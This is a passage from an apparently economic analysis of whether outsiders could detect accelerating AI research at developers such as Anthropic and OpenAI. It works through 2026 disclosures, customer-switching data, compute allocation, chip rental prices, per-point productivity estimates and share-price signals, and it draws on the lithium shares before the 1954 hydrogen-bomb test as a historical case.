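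Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require more disclosure. Oil and gas producers must report their output, average selling price and average production cost. Anthropic doesn't report token volumes, revenue or cost per token, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. With those figures, readers could tell a price war from a shift of chips to research, as in the invented example. The SEC can already ask a company for more information during its review, but that information does not automatically become public.

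A private company has to disclose much less, and what is known of OpenAI's accounts came out through the press. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, an operating margin of −160 percent. Anthropic's margin was even lower in the first half of 2025, at about −180 percent, based on the operating loss of $2.1 billion that Parekh (2026) gives in *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 8 percent. Since ordinary growth can move a developer's margin by almost 190 points in about a year, a fall of 11 points in one quarter is poor evidence of anything unusual.

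OpenAI's accounts do list cost of revenue separately, and about 81 percent of that cost went to Microsoft. PitchBook reports that OpenAI has also filed a confidential S-1. If OpenAI goes public, outsiders will be able to compare its margins with Anthropic's, but a difference will mean little unless both companies split computing costs between serving customers and research in the same way.

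## Switching: customers moving between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

If one developer began selling models much better than its rivals', customers would have good reason to switch to it. Outsiders can track such switching month by month, without waiting for quarterly accounts. In 2026, business customers moved first towards Anthropic, then shifted some of their spending back towards OpenAI. Ordinary competition is enough to explain both shifts.

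### Anthropic's rise and OpenAI's recovery

Most of the public evidence comes from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment. Each month it counts how many of its business customers paid an AI developer any amount. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the sample at more than 85,000 US businesses. The sample leans towards technology companies and misses large enterprises that pay through other services (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). Ramp sells expense-control tools, so its warnings about AI bills suit its business, but it has no obvious reason to favour either developer.

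In early December 2025, spending by companies buying AI for the first time split 60 to 40 between OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that the split was even by early January and that Anthropic was receiving more than 73 percent by mid-March. In May, Anthropic also passed OpenAI in the share of all Ramp businesses that paid it. The table combines figures from Сизов (May), Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (July) and Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (October). The June and September figures come from subtracting the monthly changes.

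| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Much of the apparent switching is companies adding a supplier or choosing their first one. OpenAI's customer base grew along with Anthropic's. Only 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6 percent, or nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers, must have paid both companies. Many of Anthropic's other customers were new to AI. *The Great AI Switching*, a dashboard that uses Ramp data up to February 2026, shows that the share of Anthropic's customers who had used another provider first fell from 78 to 34 percent in two years.

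Customers did not follow the benchmarks either. OpenAI held first place on the ECI from December to June, but Anthropic overtook it among businesses during those months. Programming probably explains the difference. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and Woolf links Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, to the rise of coding agents.

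In the summer, customer numbers and spending began to diverge. Anthropic gained more businesses than OpenAI in July, but its Fable 5 brought in only about 75 percent as much from Ramp's customers as OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 凤凰网's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese news report. By late August, OpenAI's sales to these businesses were growing faster than Anthropic's. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, praised GPT-5.6 Sol and blamed Fable 5's disappointing uptake on its price and its data rules. The two measures can diverge because 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers, so a few large firms can reverse the trend in spending while hundreds of small ones are still signing up.

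Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed in the third quarter. The first reports put revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion, slightly below the final figure. That was 45 percent more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown by nearly 150 percent. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to weaker model quality in practice, as users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and to Fable's data rules and OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the third quarter every year. Astra can't explain much of the slowdown, because OpenAI released it only four weeks before the quarter ended. At 45 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

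Some of the spending that Anthropic missed did not go to a rival's best model. In May, Kharazian warned that Anthropic earns more when customers buy more tokens, which gives it an incentive to steer them to costlier models than they need (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). Customers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In Ramp's data, the top 1 percent of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August, and frontier models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 percent within about a month (Fortune, 2026).

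SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, grew faster in the autumn than either Anthropic or OpenAI. The share of businesses paying for its products rose by more than half in October, from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Kharazian credits a good coding product and a popular agent. The company's best model had ranked only sixth on the ECI in August, so a surge of customers is poor evidence that a developer is ahead, let alone that its progress is accelerating.

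### What economists have measured

OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through one interface, publishes how many tokens each model processes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines these counts with data on firms that use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, many of them at startups, while Azure's are probably more established companies. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell AI models. OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5 percent. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that it handles just under 1 percent of the market.

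Users adopt new models quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of its tokens, and none of them existed in February. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, found that use of a new model rises quickly and stabilizes within weeks.

Whether a new model draws users away from older ones depends on the release. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while demand for OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Six months later, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, helped by subsidised prices. Use of the other top models kept growing or shrinking as before, so most of Grok's usage was apparently new. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about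 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of these firms still relied on a single model for over 90 percent of their usage, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the firms were experimenting with the others.

Estimates of how strongly users respond to price depend on whether they are choosing between hosts of the same model or between different models. Among companies that host the same open model on OpenRouter, a 10 percent lower price goes with about 11 percent more usage. This overstates how much customers care about price, because OpenRouter's software makes some of these choices automatically. Between different models, *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage for the same price difference. That comparison ignores quality, and better models usually cost more. *The Economic Depreciation of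 Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) adjusts for quality and finds about 7 percent more usage.

The same paper, which follows OpenRouter up to October 2026, finds that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that rivals' newer models take about four fifths of the lost share. Demirer and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its own predecessor covers only the 20 days on either side of the launch, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed each model's share for a year. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold in that year, so a model could lose share without losing revenue. Among frontier models still on sale after a year, the median model had lost 91 percent of its share of tokens but earned only 8 percent less than at the start.

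### What speeds or slows a switch

Routing services such as OpenRouter make trying a rival's model even easier than changing one setting. OpenRouter lets a programmer name a fallback model and can send each request to the cheapest or fastest host. In coding applications, a new frontier model typically becomes one of the ten most used the week it reaches the marketplace. Buyers take longer to move most of their work, because they first test the model on their own tasks and adapt their software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment happens within five and a half weeks.

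Large companies with negotiated contracts and carefully tested systems don't appear in these figures and probably switch more slowly. Data rules can also prevent a switch. Anthropic has to keep Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, so companies that can't allow this can't use the model.

Tools can also tie a customer to one developer. If a company has built its agents on a developer's platform, switching takes much more than changing a single setting. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a VentureBeat survey from August. Of 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's tools for building agents, 52 made them their main platform, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. The samples are small, but they suggest that Anthropic's hold on its customers was weaker than its lead in paying customers implied.

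*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that chat histories and personal settings don't transfer easily between providers either. These obstacles mattered little on OpenRouter, where closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens in mid-2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23 percent, though their total usage was still rising.

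### Small leads and large swings

Easy switching makes market share very sensitive to quality. In the model that Zhang and colleagues estimate, if two products differ only in capability $k$ and price $p$, the ratio of their shares is

$$\frac{s_A}{s_B} = e^{\,2.74\,(k_A-k_B)}\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{-0.69}$$

Capability is measured in standard deviations across the models on sale, and the models customers use improve by roughly one standard deviation a year. Suppose two developers charge the same price and split the market evenly, and one then gains a lead of 0.3 standard deviations, or three to four months of ordinary progress. The ratio of their sales becomes $e^{0.82}$, about 2.3, so the leader gets 69 percent of their combined sales.

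Customers take time to switch. After seven weeks, the median length of a lead on the ECI, the leader would have a share of about 62 percent. If the rival then released a better model, customers would start moving back. The shares would repeatedly swing by ten points or more, even though neither developer's research had sped up.

The leading developer on OpenRouter has changed often. Anthropic handled about half of the platform's tokens in early 2025, Google led with just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI took first place after its August release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80 percent of paid revenue at its peak, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Someone expecting an intelligence explosion might easily have mistaken that peak for the start of one. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash later took first place because it was cheap. It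 got there in September 2026 after its usage rose 172 percent in a week, according to Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*.

### A more telling pattern

Switching would be better evidence of an acceleration if, across many kinds of work, customers kept moving to one developer for a long time, paid more for its models, and did not return to rivals when they released new ones. Each condition rules out a common false alarm, but none is enough alone.

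A price premium rules out a price war as the cause, but it doesn't require a large lead. In the equation above, a developer that charges twice as much as its rival can still sell as many tokens if it is 0.17 standard deviations ahead, which is about two months of progress. The lead needed may be larger, because Zhang and colleagues think their method could understate how much buyers care about price.

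The kind of work matters because programmers switch so readily. A frontier model's share of programming on OpenRouter halves in nine weeks, compared with seven months for role-play, and its share of translation doesn't measurably decline in the first year. So a rush of programmers to one developer is normal, but it would be strange for translators, lawyers and marketers to all move at once. If customers were also handing whole jobs to AI, their usage should stop following office hours. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found at the end of November that businesses' token use still dropped sharply at weekends.

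A revenue gain that lasts a year is compatible with ordinary competition. Individual models lose customers quickly, but when a developer pulls ahead with a new release, the extra revenue shows no measurable decline within a year, because those customers move to its later models. To be a sign of something more, the gain would have to keep growing through several rounds of rival releases. Anthropic's rise in 2026 didn't meet this standard. It still had more paying businesses than OpenAI, but OpenAI's sales were growing faster within months of GPT-5.6 Sol's release, and most of the spending came from engineers.

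Such a pattern would also appear late. Fable 5 went on sale fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff began using a comparable model, and even OpenRouter's customers, who switch quickly, would need another five or six weeks to make half of their adjustment. If outsiders then needed more than a year of watching to rule out an ordinary lead, they would reach a conclusion nearly a year and a half after the model first existed. Customers' choices can add information about qualities that tests miss, but they cannot give an earlier warning than benchmark scores, which would be available on the day of release.

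The pattern would not appear if the developer withheld its stronger model. The businesses that Anthropic gained in spring 2026 were buying its Opus models, not Claude Mythos Preview, so anyone who inferred a hidden model from their arrival would have been right only by luck.

A narrow acceleration would give few customers other than programmers a reason to switch, and programmers' choices fluctuate the most even in ordinary times. A developer that used its chips for research instead of serving customers could even lose market share while pulling ahead in AI development.

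## Computing power moved from customers to research: OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026

If a developer's AI systems became much better at research, the developer would want more chips for them and could take some from those that serve its customers. Outsiders rarely learn how a developer divides its computing power. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the model family's general release on 9 July, contains one of the few published figures. The share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. The term presumably means running models that write code for the company's own staff.

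### A share without a starting point

OpenAI did not publish the share of its research computing that went to coding inference in either January or July. Since the share rose a hundredfold and cannot exceed 100 percent, it was at most 1 percent at the start. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would have left almost all of OpenAI's research computing for other work. A rise from 0.5 to 50 percent would mean that coding agents were using as much computing power as all the company's experiments and training runs together. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. A rise from 0.1 to 10 percent would therefore have given coding agents as large a share as those final runs had.

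Growth of 100-fold in six months means a doubling every 27 days. If the share was 1 percent in July, another six months at that rate would take it to 100 percent. Growth has to slow down soon, whether or not AI is speeding up the research.

OpenAI also did not disclose its total research computing. If the total doubled over the six months, coding inference grew 200-fold in absolute terms. Because the figure is a share of research computing, OpenAI could have produced the whole increase by running fewer experiments or by using newly delivered chips. The figure is evidence of a shift within research, which may not have reduced the computing available to customers.

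Over the same period, the number of tokens that OpenAI's staff used in agentic work grew only about 22-fold, not 100-fold. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The token count seems to cover not just research but also sales, marketing and finance, where usage may have grown more slowly. Newer models may need more computing power per token. OpenAI may also now count as research some work that it used to count elsewhere, in which case part of the hundredfold rise comes from reclassification.

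The most important figure missing from the disclosure is how much faster OpenAI's research became. OpenAI cautioned that these figures "do not measure research progress on their own", and offered test results as a more direct measure. Its RSI Index (for recursive self-improvement) combines tests based on real AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Terra, at half Sol's price, scored 56.3 percent. These scores indicate what a model can do on set tasks, not how much faster OpenAI's research now goes. In the system card for the same models, OpenAI judged that none of them reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

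### When a chip-hour is worth more in research

A developer with a fixed number of chips gains by moving a chip from customers to research as long as an extra hour of chip time is worth more to it in research than in serving customers. Each move makes the next one less attractive, because the developer gives up its least profitable customers first and runs its most promising experiments first. The developer stops moving chips when an extra hour is worth the same in both uses.

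Suppose a developer has 100 chips. If $c$ of them serve customers, the last one earns $600/c$ dollars an hour. If $r$ of them do research, the last one is worth $400/r$ dollars an hour to the company. The best division is 60 and 40, where both are worth $10. Then the developer's models become better researchers, and every hour of research is worth twice as much as before. If the developer can't get more chips, the new division satisfies

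$$\frac{600}{c} = \frac{800}{100-c}$$

which gives about 43 chips for customers and 57 for research. If it can rent as many chips as it likes at $10 an hour, it has no reason to take any from customers.

| | Before | Research value doubles, no chips to rent | Research value doubles, chips to rent at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | 60 | 43 | 60 |
| Chips doing research | 40 | 57 | 80 |
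| Extra chips rented | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Value of the last chip-hour | $10 | $14 | $10 |

Without a rental market, the developer drops every use that earns less than $14 per chip-hour, so customers compete for less capacity. If the developer can rent, it rents 40 more chips and customers notice no change. Real developers fall between these two cases, because a large renter drives up the rent. The example also leaves out that customers who leave may not come back, which gives developers a reason to protect them.

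Usage limits would probably tighten first. Monthly subscribers pay the same however much they use a model, so a developer can free chips by lowering their limits without immediately losing revenue. Higher API prices or the end of discounts would come next. The developer might also release fewer models, or release them later, because a successful launch brings in customers it has no chips to serve. Testing before a launch is a smaller reason, because it takes relatively few chips. OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6 before its release took the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on one of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about a month on a thousand of them.

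Limits, prices and rents would move the same way if customers' demand outgrew the supply of chips, as OpenAI said was happening in July. But a developer's token sales would rise if customer demand caused the shortage, and fall if it had moved chips to research. Developers don't publish these volumes regularly.

In the three months after its disclosure, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Terra available to free users, cut API prices several times and released the first GPT-6 models. These are the opposite of what we would expect if customers faced a shortage of computing power, so it is unlikely that OpenAI was taking many chips from them. This doesn't rule out a large increase in research computing, because new chips and more efficient serving could have supplied both uses.

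SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, announced this kind of shift in December. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Elon Musk said the company urgently wanted to rent chips to run Grok for customers. This would free its Colossus 2 data centre for training, apart from the capacity it had rented out. Musk wanted only chips that were already installed and running. SpaceX acted like the developer in the last column of the table, but its models were behind the leaders', and trying to catch up is also a good reason to value training highly.

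### Chip rents and what drove them in 2026

Chip rents should rise if several developers suddenly want more research computing, and they did rise in the autumn of 2026. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, cites two indexes of the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 chip. Ornn's index rose 40 percent in three months, from $6.38 to $8.92. SemiAnalysis's rose 20 percent, from $5.52 to $6.62. Scott (2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October.

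The two indices differ by more than $2 an hour for the same chip, and one rose by twice the percentage of the other, which is a reason to treat the data with caution. For most of 2026, according to 凤凰网, developers and large cloud companies tied up nearly all new capacity in contracts of up to five years. Few short-term deals remained, and their prices were badly distorted, so a modest extra order could change the published rent a lot.

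Rents fell back in November. Contract rents for the newer B300 and GB300 chips dropped 10 percent in a month, according to SemiAnalysis, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut the rent it charges for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and brokers told the outlet that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed.

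Supply explains much of the reversal. Nvidia and its partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity to market, much of it to rent for one to three years, and SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts. New American export rules also cut off some foreign customers, leaving about 300 megawatts without tenants. Сизов quotes Ornn's head of markets, who saw a single small dip when the rules took effect, and Silicon Data's head of research, who saw no effect on demand.

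The average rent could still hide an increase in research. Musk said that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections, while rents for large, well-connected clusters were still rising steeply. Training needs large clusters, so one would expect this pattern if developers were moving towards training. But Musk has large clusters to rent out, which is a reason for caution about his claim. AI agents that write code can also run on the same small clusters as chatbots, so the activity that grew 100-fold at OpenAI would raise demand for the clusters whose rents were falling.

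Parekh reports that Anthropic won't renew its lease with SpaceX on about 50,000 older H200 chips, even though it says faster research may be imminent. Anthropic may just be replacing old chips with new ones. The cluster is also small by Anthropic's standards. At SpaceX's new asking price of about $5 per chip per hour, it would cost some $180 million a month. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at $3.1 billion a month from December, when SpaceX finishes delivering the contracted capacity. Anthropic's executives told analysts that the agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027, but Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably want far more capacity.

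By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48 percent from late August to late November, while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49 percent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the cheaper tokens to open models and the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that AI companies' costs are moving further above what they can charge. But a chip-hour can become more valuable while tokens get cheaper if the chip produces more of them. For revenue per chip-hour to keep up with the rent, output per chip would have had to grow 2.9-fold (1.48 ÷ 0.51) in three months. Better software and smaller models could have provided part of that increase, and lower margins could have absorbed the remaining shortfall in revenue.

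A developer that was moving many chips from customers to research would more likely have raised its token prices, so the combination counts slightly against a large shift. Some investors expect AI that improves itself to use ever more computing power and push rents higher, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Such a rise would affect the whole industry, so it would not reveal which developer was responsible. Rents also would not show whether a developer had reassigned chips it already had.

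The shortage of memory chips is an even weaker sign, because every AI server needs memory whether it answers customers or runs experiments. Memory prices depend on how many servers the whole industry builds and on demand from phone and computer makers, not on how a developer uses its servers.

### Fifteen percent per point

Whether the extra chips should go to research depends on how much AI improves that research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this roughly by restating their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in ECI points.

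They start from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort (a combined measure of staff and computing power) have both been growing about threefold a year. On that record, 1 percent more research effort eventually yields 1 percent more efficiency. They then estimate from Epoch AI's data that a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises a model's ECI score by 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must in turn raise research effort by at least 1 percent. If $g$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one ECI point, the condition is

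$$1 \times g \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Each new ECI point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

To estimate the actual gain, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points more. Studies from the time of the older model had not established that AI made engineers faster at all, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By March 2026, the median respondent in Anthropic's survey of its research teams reported a fourfold gain. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each one contributed

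$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percent, well below the threshold. At 15 percent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. It comes from the staff's own impressions, and METR's research has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, reported gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, which over 16 points would be 2 to 4 percent per point. People's work is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, a fourfold gain in what people produce raises the total by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point. The 9 percent figure is also too high because the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, so their fourfold gain took more than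 16 points of progress.

The economists also think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. That makes their 9 percent figure less reassuring, since it is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 3 percent each, the last eight must have raised it by about 15 percent each to reach fourfold, and the developer would already be at the threshold. The calculation is decent evidence that AI research was not sustaining its own acceleration across the whole period, but it is a poor guide to the most recent models.

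The same paper gives a second way to estimate the gain per ECI point, which requires the number that OpenAI left out. If a developer spends its research budget efficiently, the gain equals the share of that budget spent on inference for research, multiplied by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Available estimates of this factor range from 0.15 to 0.3, but they are out of date and combine two separate studies. With a factor of 0.3, a developer reaches the threshold when inference takes about half of its research budget, but with a factor of 0.15 it would fall just short even if inference took the whole budget. If inference takes 10 percent of the budget, each ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent.

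Applying this method in reverse gives another reason to doubt the fourfold figure. A gain of 9 percent per point would require inference to make up 30 to 60 percent of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues think its share is still low compared with staff and experiments. Their table of existing data has no entry for this share. OpenAI's disclosure shows how much the share has grown, at least within computing, but not how large it is, so an outsider can't tell whether the company is near the threshold or far below it.

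Fast growth in research inference could even raise the threshold. The 15 percent figure assumes that research effort triples each year. If effort is now growing much faster while algorithms improve at their old pace, each unit of effort yields less than before, and AI would have to help more to compensate.

### Measuring the research itself

The figures in Anthropic's disclosure of June 2026 measure research more directly than any price does. With Claude writing most of the company's merged code, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. Staff couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became a bottleneck.

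Judgement about what to try next matters more, because people still do most of it. Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave several models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher's 51 percent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, did so 64 percent of the time.

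These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the researcher's choices were easy to beat. In a second set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. With 129 cases, each percentage also has a margin of error of roughly eight points. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, and it suggests that the models' research judgement is getting better but has not yet reached the level of a good researcher.

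Claude was already ahead of people on narrower work. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two researchers working for about a week closed 23 percent. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

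The market showed little of this. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the list price of Anthropic's best public model stayed at $5 and $25 per million tokens, while the models' research judgement improved and engineers merged more and more code. Outsiders could learn of the change from the direct measures in June, but only because Anthropic decided to publish them, and Claude itself was the judge in several of the tests.

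Regular figures from several companies would be much better than occasional disclosures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that companies could track, including the split of research spending between people and capital such as computing power, and how researchers spend their time. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also want developers to run randomised trials of how much a better model helps their researchers.

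A randomized trial could vary how much staff and computing power for experiments each research team gets, to show how well one can substitute for the other. Because this would be expensive, the economists suggest that a company instead ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, computing power is the bottleneck, and even a large number of AI researchers would speed up progress only slightly until the company had more computing power for their experiments.

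## Asset prices and national statistics: from lithium shares in 1954 to interest rates in 2026

Outsiders mostly learn how fast a developer's research is going when the developer decides to tell them. Financial markets could be another source of information, because anyone who knows a valuable secret can profit by trading on it, and enough trading moves the price. In 1954 an economist used share prices this way to identify lithium as a secret ingredient of the hydrogen bomb.

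### Lithium shares and the hydrogen bomb

Armen Alchian worked at RAND, which then advised the US military. He and the other economists there knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb but not which metal went into it, and a colleague who knew refused to say. Alchian looked up the producers of the likely metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, in a government yearbook, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Lithium Corporation of America stood out. He circulated a memo, and RAND's management suppressed it within days.

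In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) reconstructed the lost study from prices in old issues of the Wall Street Journal. The memo was probably about Castle Bravo, the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel, held on 1 March 1954.

| Date | Lithium Corp. share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 1953 | $5.25 | |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.13 | |
| 26 February 1954 | $8.88 | Last trading day before the test |
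| 8 March 1954 | $10.00 | Newspapers still describe the test as atomic |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.13 | Nine days after the first report of a hydrogen blast |
| 31 March 1954 | $11.38 | |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 | |

Lithium Corp. gained 461 percent in 1954, while the three other metal producers in the study gained between 61 and 64 percent. Lithium Corp.'s 73 percent rise in the two months before the test matters most as an early warning. Newhard found no news about commercial uses of lithium that could explain it, and suspects that insiders were buying.

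Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and said he wrote the memo in January, before the test. In the newspaper prices, however, the shares did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test. Someone writing in late January would have seen a gain of nearly 50 percent that month, after a 13 percent loss in December. That is suggestive, but a small company's shares can rise that much for many reasons. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, retested the finding with more rigorous methods and confirmed it, though the results depend somewhat on which months are used as the baseline for normal returns.

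The inference worked partly because Alchian already knew that the programme existed and only had to choose among a handful of metals. Lithium Corp. was also small and specialised, so government orders could transform its business. Its sales doubled in 1955 and again in 1956, and by about 1961 more than half of all lithium production went to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. Newhard left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse because they were too large and diversified for one metal to move their shares. Some people also knew about the lithium fuel already, since the commission had agreed in June 1951, almost three years before the test, to start producing it.

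People also retell the story because Alchian was right. They would have forgotten an analyst who wrongly picked beryllium.

### Nvidia after DeepSeek

AI has no equivalent of lithium, because every frontier developer needs chips, memory and electricity, and the companies that supply them are mostly enormous and sell to the whole industry. Investors' best-known attempt to price a research advance through a supplier's shares came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion. They were reacting to DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's best and seemed to have needed far fewer chips.

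A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1 for anyone to download. In December it had published the low cost of training the underlying model, yet Nvidia's shares closed at a record high in early January. Nvidia's shares fell after the public could read DeepSeek's results, unlike Lithium Corp.'s, which rose before the public knew what was in the bomb. If anyone at DeepSeek traded on the results before they were published, the trades had no visible effect on Nvidia's share price.

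Nvidia's shares recovered within months, as investors decided that cheaper AI might increase demand for chips. A breakthrough in algorithms can therefore raise or lower a chip supplier's share price. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates on which leading developers released major models. They found that Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around those dates than around random ones.

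### Ten days of Anthropic's share price

A developer's own shares should be more informative than a supplier's. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November 2026, and they first traded at $111.50, according to the German report *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026). The next week the price fell as low as $73.85. On 30 November it rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45, according to *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), AiSeek's summary of reports from other outlets. On 3 December it reached $123.18.

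The rally of 56 percent in six days was faster than any rise in Lithium Corp.'s shares before Castle Bravo. It also had several public causes. The gains began on 25 November, the day after Axios reported on the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) links the record to public news about AI and cryptography. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), another German report, mentions that Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq-100 share index. Funds that copy the index must buy shares in any company that joins, regardless of its research. Buyers could have read all of this in the news, so the rally is no evidence that a secret had leaked.

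Even a real leak would be hard to detect from share prices. Suppose investors think a share of Anthropic is worth $100 if its research continues normally and $500 if the company alone has begun an intelligence explosion. If they put the chance of an explosion at 1 percent, they will pay $104. If some of them learn enough to raise that chance to 5 percent, the price rises 15 percent, to $120. Anthropic's shares gained more than that on 30 November alone.

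Alchian could compare lithium shares with beryllium shares. To separate news about Anthropic from news about AI in general, an investor would want to compare its shares with those of similar companies, but OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. By 3 December, Anthropic's shares had traded for only ten days, far too short a time to show how much they normally move.

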